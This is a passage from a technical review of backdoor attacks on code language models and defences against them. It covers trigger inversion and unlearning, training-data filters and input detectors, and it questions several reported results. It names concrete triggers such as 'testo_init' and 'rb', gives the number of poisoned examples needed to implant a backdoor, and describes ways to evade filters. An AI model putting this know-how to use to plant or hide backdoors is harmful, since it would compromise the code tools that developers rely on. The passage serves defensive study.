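Their own method first trains an ordinary model and applies tiny, deliberately misleading changes to each training picture. It discards pictures whose predicted class withstands those changes, since a strong trigger may be holding the prediction in place. It then trains a new model on misleadingly altered versions of the remaining pictures. This kept the ASR below 7% for all seven attacks, but average accuracy was only 83%. Ordinary training on the same remaining pictures gave 93% to 94% and was enough to stop three of the attacks. The ten-point loss came from the last step,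 which was needed mainly for subtler triggers. (That step also protects against misleading changes to inputs when the model is in use, so the loss buys more than backdoor protection.)

### Recovering the trigger from a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model can't change how it was trained. EliBadCode, the method of Sun and colleagues, repairs the model after training. It first searches for a pattern that acts like the attacker's trigger (trigger inversion), then uses that pattern to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

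For each possible label $y$, inversion looks for the tokens $t_y$ that most reliably push clean inputs towards that label:

$$t_y = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[L(f(s \oplus t),\, y)\big],$$

where $s \oplus t$ is the code $s$ with the tokens $t$ inserted into an identifier. In defect detection, one search looks for a name that makes vulnerable functions appear safe, and another looks for the opposite. If the model has a backdoor, the attacker's target label should be much easier to reach.

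The search proceeds in five steps.

1. EliBadCode discards tokens that can't legally appear in a name. For CodeBERT and Java, this reduces 50,265 candidates to 15,838.
2. In each clean function, it masks every identifier in turn and finds the one whose loss affects the model least. The candidate trigger goes there.
3. It starts with five random tokens and uses gradients to shortlist replacements. It then tries 64 random replacements of single tokens and keeps the best. This step repeats 100 times.
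4. It compares the results for the different labels. If one label is unusually easy to reach, EliBadCode classifies the model as backdoored.
5. It removes each of the five tokens in turn and keeps only those whose removal changes the loss appreciably.

The second step is there because a carefully chosen name can also mislead an unpoisoned model. In one test, such a name worked only in certain positions, while the planted name `testo_init` worked in every position. Searching at the least influential position therefore favours real triggers. It also cut the search from 52 rounds to 25.

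Unlearning doesn't require an exact copy of the trigger. It worked on one defect-detection model even though the recovered trigger was six single-character edits away from the actual one, `testo_init`, which has only ten characters.

### Breaking the link, or reversing it

Sun and colleagues give the unlearning objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(s),y)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[L(f_\theta(s\oplus t^*),\,y^*)\big].$$

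The first term of the training objective preserves the model's answers on clean code. The second penalizes the model for predicting the attacker's target label $y^*$ when the recovered trigger $t^*$ is present. Training updates only the last layer, because updating every layer with so little data lowered accuracy on clean code.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why an objective of this form can redirect a backdoor instead of removing it. Let $z_k$ be the raw score of label $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. For the loss on the target label,

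$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*}-1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y^*).$$

Raising this loss lowers the target label's score and raises all the others. The model can then learn to associate the trigger with another label. Neither clean accuracy nor the usual attack success rate (ASR) would show this.

The second term also has no stopping point for training. Suppose that, without the trigger, the model would classify a certain function as safe with probability 0.3. The right repair would restore 0.3, but the objective keeps improving as the probability falls to 0.01 and then 0.001. That would explain EliBadCode's suspiciously low ASR of 0.24% on one CodeBERT model.

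However, Sun and colleagues describe the procedure in two ways. In their account of the method, they give triggered examples the target label and raise the loss on it, but in their experimental settings they say these examples have their correct labels. Training with correct labels on both safe and vulnerable functions would teach the model to ignore the trigger, so the ASR should settle near the ordinary error rate. The very low ASRs they report fit the first description better.

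Chapagain and colleagues propose an objective without this problem. It compares the model's predictions for the same text with and without the trigger and penalises any difference between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x^t)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x^t)\,\Vert\,f(x)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty reaches zero when the trigger makes no difference, so it gives no reason to push further. Other terms preserve accuracy on clean text, align the model's internal representations of the two versions and keep its parameters close to their original values. Chapagain and colleagues developed the method for text classifiers and need a known or reconstructed trigger, which inversion could supply for code.

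### What EliBadCode achieved

Sun and colleagues tested CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder with three attacks, all of which rename identifiers and poison 2% of the training data. CodePoisoner replaces the function name with `testo_init`. BadCode adds `rb` to an existing name. AFRAIDOOR computes a different misleading name for each program. The table shows accuracy for defect detection and F1 for clone detection, averaged across the three models.

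| Task | Attack | Clean score before | Clean score after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodePoisoner | 64.1 | 63.4 | 99.0% | 0.9% |
| Defect detection | BadCode | 63.8 | 62.6 | 99.8% | 2.6% |
| Defect detection | AFRAIDOOR | 62.2 | 61.6 | 95.9% | 10.3% |
| Clone detection | CodePoisoner | 94.2 | 96.7 | 100% | 4.7% |
| Clone detection | BadCode | 94.0 | 96.6 | 100% | 6.1% |
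| Clone detection | AFRAIDOOR | 91.2 | 93.2 | 94.4% | 15.1% |

The paper's summary highlights the second row, where the ASR fell from 99.76% to 2.64%, and gives the accuracy loss as 0.01%. The detailed results show a loss of 1.19 percentage points. Somebody probably wrote the loss as a fraction, 0.01, and later added a percentage sign. A loss of 1.2 points is modest, but it is about an eighth of the accuracy these models gain over always answering "safe".

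The ASR here includes functions that the model would have misclassified without the trigger. If it counted only answers that the trigger changed, the ASR for an undefended CodeBERT could hardly reach 100%, because the model already misses many vulnerable functions.

In clone detection, the repaired models scored higher than before the repair. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, and their control experiment supports that explanation. When they trained the backdoored models further on the same amount of clean data without any trigger, F1 rose by about as much. The ASR stayed above 96%, so ordinary further training doesn't remove these backdoors. Compared with that control, unlearning lowered performance very slightly in clone detection and by about 1.2 points in defect detection.

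The clone-detection results are also more convincing evidence that the backdoors were actually removed. Repaired models with an F1 near 97 make few ordinary mistakes on this task, so an ASR of 5% to 6% is about what one would expect if the backdoor were gone. AFRAIDOOR's ASR of 15% suggests that some of its effect survived.

EliBadCode was least effective on code search. The attack raised the ranking of snippets that contained the trigger whenever a query included the word "file". In CodeBERT, it moved these snippets from around 50th place out of 100 to 10th, and EliBadCode moved them back only to 25th. The quality of ordinary search results did not change.

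In a larger code model, a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, EliBadCode left an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.9% in defect detection and 5.2% in clone detection. Sun and colleagues also tried to evade their own method with triggers longer than the five tokens it searches for. With ten tokens, the ASR after repair rose to 4.8% in defect detection and 9.2% in clone detection, so recovering part of a long trigger was evidently enough to keep the ASR low.

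### Repair depends on detection

Inversion is a form of detection, and the repair fails if inversion fails. When Sun and colleagues left out the vocabulary filter, the search could not find a useful trigger and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The same happened with fewer than 20 clean examples. Their main experiments used 30 clean examples per label for the search and a clean set equal to 10% of the training data for unlearning. Someone who has only downloaded a model may not have that much clean data.

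EliBadCode searches only for names. It has not been tested on triggers such as `int capacity = 5333;`, and its vocabulary filter removes the spaces and symbols that such a statement needs. It also requires access to the model's parameters. The search works for classification because there are only a few labels to try, and Sun and colleagues adapted it to code search by looking for the target word as well. A model that writes code has no short list of outputs to try.

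EliBadCode was tested on six clean and 18 backdoored models to see whether it could tell them apart. It raised no false alarms, but six clean models are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. Even if the true rate were 39%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms.

Unlearning does little harm if a clean model is mistaken for a backdoored one. In tests on clean models, it lowered accuracy in defect detection by 0.1 to 1.0 points and raised F1 in clone detection. A mistaken repair also happens only once, whereas an input detector can raise false alarms repeatedly. Inversion took only 23 to 53 minutes and does not have to be repeated for each input.

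In a further test on two attacks, Sun and colleagues also used the recovered trigger to help ONION and a similar defence remove matching tokens from inputs. The ASR fell to zero without any unlearning, which suggests that much of the difficulty in purifying inputs comes from not knowing what to remove.

### Learning from flagged inputs

Another way to combine detection and repair is to wait for suspicious inputs and train the model on them. Hu, Ding and colleagues do this in *DUP* for models that classify ordinary text. Their detector computes two quantities from the model's internal representation of each input. The first is the distance from typical clean inputs, measured in the three layers that best separate the classes. The second is how strongly a single direction dominates the changes from one layer to the next. The detector combines the two and flags inputs with high totals, using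 a cut-off chosen to flag about 5% of clean inputs.

DUP then copies the model and trains the copy to give different outputs from the original on flagged inputs and correct answers on clean ones. Training updates only small added components, so it takes little compute.

These are the results for BERT, a widely used language model, on a dataset of film reviews:

| Trigger | Triggered inputs missed | False-alarm rate | ASR after repair |
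|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 0% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| A fixed sentence | 0% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| A biblical writing style | 32.1% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| A particular sentence structure | 44.0% | 6.2% | 5.5% |

In the last row, blocking flagged inputs would have let through 44% of those with the trigger, yet the repaired model gave the attacker's answer to only 5.5%. Once unlearning has enough examples to show what the trigger does, it can stop triggered inputs that the detector would have missed. A mediocre detector may therefore be more useful as a source of training examples than as a filter.

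DUP is weaker when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand contained a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 6% would make about 98% of the flagged inputs clean, so most of the answers DUP trained the model to abandon would be correct. DUP can't begin until the attacker has used the trigger. The experimental conditions also favoured DUP, because Hu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than is usual in work on code.

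The loss of accuracy is uncertain because the DUP paper doesn't report the undefended models' accuracy with these results. A rough comparison is a rival defence that left the writing-style backdoor almost intact. It scored 93.2% on a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 91.5% on a Qwen model of similar size, against 90.6% and 87.3% for DUP, so DUP may have lowered accuracy by three or four points. DUP's ASR was zero on both models. This again looks more like the trigger's effect was reversed than removed, because the repaired models misclassified enough clean reviews that some errors on triggered reviews would be expected too.

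Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the backdoored model to represent poisoned and clean inputs similarly. This roughly doubled the attack success rate after repair for the writing-style trigger, to 12.3%, and had smaller effects on the other triggers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, looked for a way to remove backdoors without first detecting them. They planted several backdoors in general language models of one to eight billion parameters, then removed one at a time. To remove each one, they inserted its known trigger into 1% of the training texts and kept the original continuations, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. This method does not reward the model for redirecting the trigger.

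Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning a trigger that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Unlearning triggers that changed the text to uppercase or lowercase had the same effect, but training on clean text alone did not. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also removing an attacker's unknown backdoor.

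Removing one kind of backdoor in order to remove others looks less promising for code. Triggers that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor, with an average attack success rate close to 100%. The usual target outputs in experiments on code generation are also fixed strings, such as an infinite loop or an extra condition that lets an attacker into a database.

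## How well can poisoned examples be found in training data?

A filter can find nearly all the poisoned examples if the attacker inserts a conspicuous trigger into many of them. KillBadCode, a filter designed for code, had 100% recall in all 20 of its main tests but also removed about 7% of the clean examples. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two older and more widely used methods, are much less reliable on code. They often delete many clean examples and leave the backdoor working.

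### What each kind of mistake costs

Removing a clean example by mistake usually does little harm, because the example is one of thousands and filtering it out doesn't change any user's input. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, removed 10% or 15% of a training set for code summarisation, even when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of it. The retrained models usually scored within about one BLEU point of the original model's 17.7.

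Missed examples are more dangerous, because a few of them can keep the backdoor alive. Yang and colleagues measured how few when they poisoned Bugs2Fix, which has 46,680 training examples, with a piece of unused code. These are the attack success rates without any defence:

| Model | 0.1% poisoned (about 47 examples) | 0.5% (about 233) | 1% (about 467) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 47% | 92% | 97% |
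| GraphCodeBERT | 21% | 96% | 97% |
| CodeGen | 86% | 98% | 97% |
| CodeT5 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| CodeT5+ | 87% | 99% | 97% |

If the attacker poisons 1% of the data, a filter with a recall of 90% leaves about 47 poisoned examples. That was enough for the attack to work at least 86% of the time in three of the five models. In general, if the attacker plants $N$ examples and $n$ are enough to implant the backdoor, the filter's recall must exceed $1 - n/N$ to prevent it. At 5% poisoning, $N$ is 2,334, so even a recall of 98% leaves about 47.

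The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the trigger. When the trigger was a function name, 47 examples gave CodeT5 an ASR of 0.04%, but 233 gave it 99%. At 1% poisoning, a detector with 90% recall would therefore stop this trigger almost completely but barely weaken the unused-code trigger in the same model.

An attacker may need even fewer poisoned examples when the dataset is small. Pisces has 1,600 training examples, and 16 poisoned ones gave CodeT5+ an ASR of 93% when the trigger "bb" appeared three times in each. The model went through Pisces 20 times, compared with twice for Bugs2Fix, and the extra passes probably helped the attacker.

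Le and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that attacks on large language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, however large the dataset. If the same is true of code models, attackers can poison a much smaller share of a large dataset than the 1% to 10% that most filter experiments use.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues developed spectral signatures to find poisoned examples in the training data of image classifiers. They reasoned that poisoned examples share a trigger, so a model trained on them should represent them in a similarly unusual way.

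1. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal representation $R(x_j)$ of each example, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Within each class, the defender subtracts the average representation $\bar R$ from every example's representation. This centres them on zero.
3. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the top singular direction $v$, along which the centred representations vary most.
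4. Each example gets an outlier score, $\tau_j = \big((R(x_j)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$, which is high if the example lies far out along that direction.
5. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the attacker is thought to have poisoned, and trains a new model on the rest.

The method works only if the trigger causes more variation than anything else in the code. Suppose that a share $p$ of the examples is poisoned and the trigger shifts each of their representations by the same amount $\delta$. This adds $p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along the direction of the shift. If ordinary differences between programs cause a variance of up to $\sigma^2$ in some other direction, the trigger's direction comes out on top only when roughly

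$$\lVert\delta\rVert > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

For a trigger to appear in the top direction, the shift has to be about 3.3 times $\sigma$ at 10% poisoning, 4.6 times at 5% and 10 times at 1%. Programs differ in length, purpose and structure, so a rare trigger can easily be absent from the top direction but still appear in the fifth or the tenth. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the method to code and found that scoring examples along ten directions worked better than scoring them along one. Most later experiments on code copied that setting.

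### How much the settings matter

Le and colleagues tested whether that choice was a good one. They trained models to summarise Python functions, and the attacker's target output was the sentence "This function is load from the disk safely." They tried 28 versions of spectral signatures, which differed in the number of directions, the share of data removed and the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5). Without a defence, every attack worked 100% of the time. The table compares the usual settings with the best of the 28:

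| Trigger | Settings | ASR at 1% poisoning | ASR at 5% | ASR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | Usual | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| One fixed pattern | Best | 0% | 28% | 42% |
| Unused code that varies | Usual | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Unused code that varies | Best | 0% | 4% | 99% |
| Names fitted to each program | Usual | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Names fitted to each program | Best | 0% | 0% | 14% |

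Better settings made a large difference at 5% and 10% poisoning. But Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining the models and measuring the ASR, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. The table therefore shows the best that tuning could achieve, and a real defender would probably do worse.

The number of directions mattered most at 1% poisoning, as the variance calculation would suggest. At that rate, the average ASR was 98% with one to three directions and 11% with ten or more. At higher poisoning rates, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error. A defender would need to know the poisoning rate to use this pattern.

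More poisoning made the attacks harder to stop because it left the filter less room for error. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the filter removes 15%, two thirds of what it removes must be poisoned for it to catch every poisoned example. If it removes only 10%, everything it removes must be poisoned.

Le and colleagues also found that a filter's recall was a poor guide to the ASR of the retrained model. Across all settings, the rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) with the defence's success was 0.31 for recall and 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. This gap is understandable when poisoning rates differ, because 90% recall leaves ten times as many poisoned examples at 10% poisoning as at 1%. But at any one poisoning rate the two measures should rank the settings almost identically, so it is hard to see why the correlations at 5% were −0.05 for recall and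 0.57 for the clean share.

Even the share of poisoned examples left in the data isn't enough to predict whether a particular trigger will work. With the best settings at 5% poisoning, about 0.17% of the remaining data still contained the fixed pattern. This implies a recall of 97%, yet the attack worked 28% of the time. When the triggers were names fitted to each program, the share left was about twice as high, but the attack never worked.

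In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attacker poisoned 1% of the data. Using 50 directions instead of ten lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for varied unused code and from 25% to 12.5% for fitted names, but the rate for the fixed pattern stayed at 100%. These success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from very few test examples.

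### Activation clustering

Activation clustering also starts from a model trained on the suspect data. Its premise is that the model may label an ordinary function "safe" because of its code and a poisoned one "safe" because of the trigger, so the model's internal representations of the two should differ.

1. The defender collects the representations of all examples with a given label and compresses them to fewer dimensions.
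2. An algorithm called k-means divides them into two groups, so that each example is as close as possible to the centre of its group.
3. If one group is small enough, the defender treats it as poisoned and deletes it.
4. The defender trains a new model on the remaining data.

Activation clustering can fail because its k-means step always produces two groups, whether or not a trigger is present. If only 1% of the examples are poisoned, the best split may separate long functions from short ones. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports one clone-detection test in which activation clustering removed 49% of the clean examples and none of the poisoned ones.

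### The two methods in the CodePurify comparison

Mu and colleagues included both filters in their CodePurify comparison, with these results after retraining:

| Task | Model | Clean score, no defence | Clean score, spectral signatures | Clean score, activation clustering | ASR, spectral signatures | ASR, activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 62.5 | 62.6 | 57.4 | 65% | 69% |
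| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 60.5 | 60.2 | 56.1 | 69% | 85% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 96.9 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 100% | 91% |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 93.0 | 100% | 81% |
| Program repair | CodeBERT | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 75% | 15% |
| Program repair | CodeT5 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 73% | 15% |

Spectral signatures barely lowered clean scores, but on clone detection they left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100% in all 16 settings. This may be because the method finds few poisoned examples: in Yuan and colleagues' clone-detection tests, it found only 1% of them on average. On program repair, Mu and colleagues' average combines two very different results. The ASR stayed between 96% and 98% when the trigger was unused code, but fell to 6% or less when it was a renamed identifier.

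Activation clustering worked well on program repair, except for one near-total failure for each model. On defect detection, always answering "safe" is 54% accurate. Activation clustering lowered CodeBERT's accuracy by five points, about three fifths of the model's advantage over that baseline. In one run, CodeT5's accuracy fell to 50%, below the baseline, while the trigger still worked 99.9% of the time.

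These losses are much larger than those Le and colleagues saw after removing 15% of their data. Yuan and colleagues found that activation clustering removed 26% of the clean defect-detection examples on average, and up to 44%. The kind of examples removed may also matter, not just the number. A filter that deletes a group of similar functions can remove most of the evidence for one kind of vulnerability, while random deletion leaves some examples of each kind.

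The two teams' results for activation clustering also conflict. Both poisoned 1% of the same program-repair dataset with unused code that varied from example to example. Yuan and colleagues reported a recall of 99.8%, but in Mu and colleagues' test the attack still worked 98% of the time after filtering. When the unused code was fixed, Yuan and colleagues' recall was only 30%, while the attack in Mu and colleagues' test worked about 1% of the time. The two teams used different target outputs and may also have used different settings. A defender can't assume that a good published result for this method will hold for another dataset or attack.

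### KillBadCode, a filter based on unusual tokens

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* introduced KillBadCode, a method based on the assumption that triggers make code less natural, meaning less predictable from the way people normally write programs. It doesn't train a model on the suspect data. Yuan and colleagues extended the method in a journal version, called DetBadCode.

The original method works as follows.

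1. The defender trains a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 snippets of code known to be clean.
2. For every snippet in the suspect dataset, KillBadCode deletes one token at a time and measures whether the rest becomes more predictable.
3. It adds up the improvements for each distinct token across the whole dataset.
4. It treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as parts of a trigger.
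5. It deletes every example that contains any of them.

If $H(s)$ is the cross-entropy of a snippet $s$ (the logarithm of its perplexity under the 4-gram model), the total for a token $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{s}\;\sum_{i:\,s_i=t}\max\big(0,\;H(s)-H(s_{\setminus i})\big),$$

where $s_{\setminus i}$ is the snippet without its $i$-th token.

The main difference from ONION, which judges each input separately, is that this method adds up each token's scores over the whole dataset. In one snippet, deleting the ordinary token `hex` improved predictability more than deleting the trigger `rb`. But `rb` had by far the larger total over all the snippets, because the attacker had to repeat it in hundreds of examples to create the backdoor.

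Yuan and colleagues used ONION to filter training data. On defect detection, it flagged 69% of clean examples but only 25% of poisoned ones. It also flagged a larger share of clean examples than of poisoned ones on the other three tasks. Removing the flagged examples would therefore increase the poisoned share of the data.

On defect-detection data poisoned with the trigger `rb`, KillBadCode worked better with a small language model than with larger ones. With a 4-gram model, its false-alarm rate was 3.8%. With CodeBERT, the false-alarm rate rose to 65% and recall fell to 60%. With CodeLlama, recall was 100%, but KillBadCode also flagged 93% of the clean examples. Yuan and colleagues explain that the larger models use context from the whole snippet, so one strange token hardly affects their predictions. The 4-gram model predicts each token from only the previous three, and its training data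 did not contain the trigger.

### Recall, false alarms and speed

The main tests covered five attacks on each of four tasks, with 1% of the data poisoned. Two attacks add short tokens such as `rb` to names, two insert unused code, and one renames an identifier. Recall was 100% for every attack on every task.

The journal version adds two checks to reduce false alarms. The first discards candidate tokens that don't occur much more often with one label than with the other, since a trigger should occur more often with the attacker's target label. The second keeps an example if the suspicious token is an essential part of its code. In `get_credential_rb`, `rb` is probably an addition, because removing it leaves a sensible name with the same meaning. Yuan and colleagues tested these checks on three of the five attacks, including the two with the most false alarms.

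| Task | False-alarm rate, original method, five attacks | Time, original method | False-alarm rate, original method, three attacks | False-alarm rate with both checks, same three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 10.1% | 20 minutes | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Clone detection | 9.1% | 21 minutes | 13.3% | 6.4% |
| Code search | 6.1% | 43 minutes | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Program repair | 2.0% | 5 minutes | 2.6% | 2.0% |

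The new checks left recall at 100% and added between three and 12 minutes. (The paper's summary gives the original method's average false-alarm rate as 8.3%, but the detailed results average 6.8%.)

Spectral signatures and activation clustering took a little over half an hour on defect detection but almost 25 hours on program repair. Nearly all of that time went into training a model on the poisoned data, and the defender then has to throw that model away. KillBadCode trains its 4-gram model on the clean snippets in about a second.

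The filter raised the most false alarms when the trigger was a renamed identifier. Even with both checks, it removed 14% of clean examples on defect detection and code search. A likely reason is that a tokeniser splits a name such as `testo_init` into pieces, and `init` is common in ordinary code.

Yuan and colleagues also report 96% precision for one defect-detection test with a 3.8% false-alarm rate. That precision is consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. At the stated poisoning rate of 1%, the filter would delete about 820 clean functions along with the 218 poisoned ones, so its precision would be about 21%. Losing 3.8% of the clean functions to remove the poisoned ones is still a good tradeoff for a training-data filter.

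### What happens after retraining

Yuan and colleagues trained CodeBERT on the filtered datasets and compared it with models trained on clean and on poisoned data. The attack worked at least 96% of the time in every undefended model. The scores below are accuracy for defect detection, F1 for clone detection and BLEU for repair.

| Task | Score, clean training | Score, poisoned training | Score, filtered training | ASR, clean training | ASR, filtered training |
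|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 63.5 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 30.8% | 33.5% |
| Clone detection | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Program repair | 78.4 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 0% | 3.8% |

Filtering lowered every score by 0.3 points or less compared with poisoned training, although it removed about a tenth of the clean examples for defect detection. The defect detection score was nearly two points lower than after training on clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) came close to that of an unpoisoned model on all three tasks. In code search, triggered snippets moved from the top 5% of the rankings back to about the middle, where they would be without a backdoor. The filter also worked for a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, whose ASR on defect detection fell from 98% to 57%, almost exactly the same as after clean training.

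The program-repair results cast doubt on the perfect recall. Removing every poisoned example should have brought the ASR to zero, as in the model trained on clean data. The ASR did fall to zero for one attack, but it was still 15% when the attacker chose among five trigger tokens. Some poisoned examples probably remained in the retraining data.

### The need for clean code

KillBadCode depends heavily on its small collection of clean code. When 0.5% of that collection contained the trigger, equivalent to ten snippets in a collection of 2,000, recall on program repair fell from 100% to 0.11%. The 4-gram model had learned the trigger as normal code, so deleting it no longer made a snippet more predictable.

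The clean code can come from a different source than the suspect data. On clone detection, recall stayed at 100% when the clean snippets came from a different Java dataset. Yuan and colleagues suggest using well-known benchmarks, checking samples by hand and training several 4-gram models on separate parts of the clean collection to see whether they pick out the same tokens. These precautions should help, but an attacker who can contribute to public repositories may be able to poison the "clean" collection too.

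The filter's recall also depends on how it divides code into tokens. Average recall on defect detection was 8% when the filter used CodeBERT's tokeniser instead of CodeLlama's. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to CodeBERT's larger tokens, which can hide a short trigger inside a longer piece of a name.

The original method always selects ten tokens, even if nobody has poisoned the data, so a defender can't use it to find out whether an attack has taken place. It will also delete some clean examples from every dataset. Recall was 100% in all tests with poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test a rate of 0.1%, which was enough for several of Yang and colleagues' backdoors. A trigger's total shrinks as the number of poisoned examples falls, so at some point it must drop below the totals of ordinary tokens.

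### CodeDetector and a failed replication

*Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed CodeDetector, an earlier filter for code. CodeDetector trains a model on the suspect data, then finds influential tokens using integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each input token affects a prediction. It then tests how much each of these tokens lowers the model's performance on other code. If the drop is at least 30%, CodeDetector treats the token as part of a trigger and removes every example that contains it. If no token passes the test, it labels the dataset clean.

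With 2% of the data poisoned, CodeDetector found every poisoned example for four of five kinds of trigger. Its precision for those four ranged from 73.5% to 99.5%, and it wrongly flagged less than 1% of clean examples. It found 41% of the poisoned examples for the fifth kind, statements that a language model wrote to fit each program.

Yuan and colleagues could not reproduce the results reported for CodeDetector. Their version had a recall of zero on defect detection, clone detection and code search, and at most 3.3% on program repair. They argue that the method fails when a trigger consists of several tokens that matter only in combination. In one clone-detection model, a complete unused `if` statement lowered the F1 score from 98 to zero, but no single token from it lowered the score by more than about one point.

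That explains why CodeDetector failed on unused code, but not why it failed on `rb`, a single-token trigger of the kind Yuan and colleagues say it can handle. They wrote their own version of CodeDetector because they considered the original code unavailable, although Li and colleagues say they released it. Yuan and colleagues also asked the original team for help but got no reply. They report the same range of false-alarm rates on code search for CodeDetector as for KillBadCode, 1.11% to 20.31%, which suggests a copying error. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against CodeDetector itself.

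## How well can a triggered input be recognised when the model is in use?

A detector can recognise almost every input in which an unused line of code has changed the model's answer. However, OSeqL, a detector built for code models, also flags at least a quarter of ordinary inputs, and most of them on clone detection. Its flags can help a person looking for an attack, but if a program acts on them automatically, the model can become less accurate than one that always answers "safe".

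### Removing one line at a time

Hussain and colleagues designed OSeqL around the fact that deleting a trigger usually brings back the model's normal answer.

1. OSeqL makes one copy of the input for each line, with that line removed. For clone detection, it first joins the two functions into one text.
2. The model classifies every copy, and OSeqL records each label and score.
3. A statistical test picks out the scores that lie far from the rest.
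4. OSeqL discards any outlier whose label matches the model's original answer. If several remain, it keeps the one whose score is furthest from the original.
5. It shows the corresponding line to a person, who decides whether it is a trigger, for example by checking whether the rest of the program uses it.

If no outlier remains after the fourth step, OSeqL reports that the input has no trigger. The method needs the model's labels and scores but not its parameters.

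Hussain and colleagues tried three outlier tests, which performed about equally well. The simplest uses the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. A score is an outlier if it lies outside the range

$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1) \quad\text{to}\quad Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1).$$

For the QEMU function, the outlier bounds were 0.000075 and 0.001475, which imply quartiles of 0.0006 and 0.00095. The score is presumably the probability of "vulnerable", so with a typical line removed, the model assigned a probability of more than 99.9% to the function being safe. Removing `int capacity = 5333;` changed the prediction to "vulnerable", which means a score above 0.5, hundreds of times the upper bound. Removing any other line produced no outlier.

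The same trigger was harder to isolate in a function that shifts the bits of a number. The bounds were wide (−0.35 to 0.66) because removing ordinary lines also changed the score a lot. Only the trigger and the line after it fell outside the bounds, and OSeqL chose the trigger because removing it had the larger effect.

### Nearly every trigger, and many ordinary inputs

These results are from the quartile test. PLBART is another small code model. RoBERTa and BART are general language models that Hussain and colleagues trained on the same tasks.

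| Task | Model | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged, ignoring lone braces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 441 of 442 | 266 of 448 (59%) | 122 (27%) |
| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 408 of 436 | 294 of 448 (66%) | 115 (26%) |
| Defect detection | PLBART | 505 of 511 | 232 of 511 (45%) | 221 (43%) |
| Defect detection | RoBERTa | 626 of 631 | 399 of 635 (63%) | 295 (46%) |
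| Defect detection | BART | 535 of 550 | 426 of 550 (77%) | 173 (31%) |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 500 of 500 | 434 of 500 (87%) | 432 (86%) |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 500 of 500 | 396 of 500 (79%) | 387 (77%) |
| Clone detection | PLBART | 500 of 500 | 316 of 500 (63%) | 316 (63%) |
| Clone detection | BART | 500 of 500 | 477 of 500 (95%) | 470 (94%) |

The last column leaves out flags on lines that contain only a curly brace, which are common in C. Removing a brace leaves code that doesn't parse, which may change the model's answer. A program can safely ignore most of these flags. Doing so more than halved CodeBERT's false alarms on defect detection without losing any triggers, although it lowered CodeT5's recall from 94% to 91%.

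Hussain and colleagues report an average F1 score of 77.5% for their detector, OSeqL. Half of the test inputs contained triggers, so a detector that flagged every input would score 67%, which makes the average less impressive. On clone detection, OSeqL scored between 68% and 77%.

### Why ordinary lines change the answer

Function length partly explains OSeqL's false alarms. The functions in the defect-detection test averaged 55 lines, and one line that flips the answer can be enough to cause a false alarm. If each line independently had a 0.6% chance of causing one, OSeqL would flag about 28% of clean functions, and it would flag longer functions more often.

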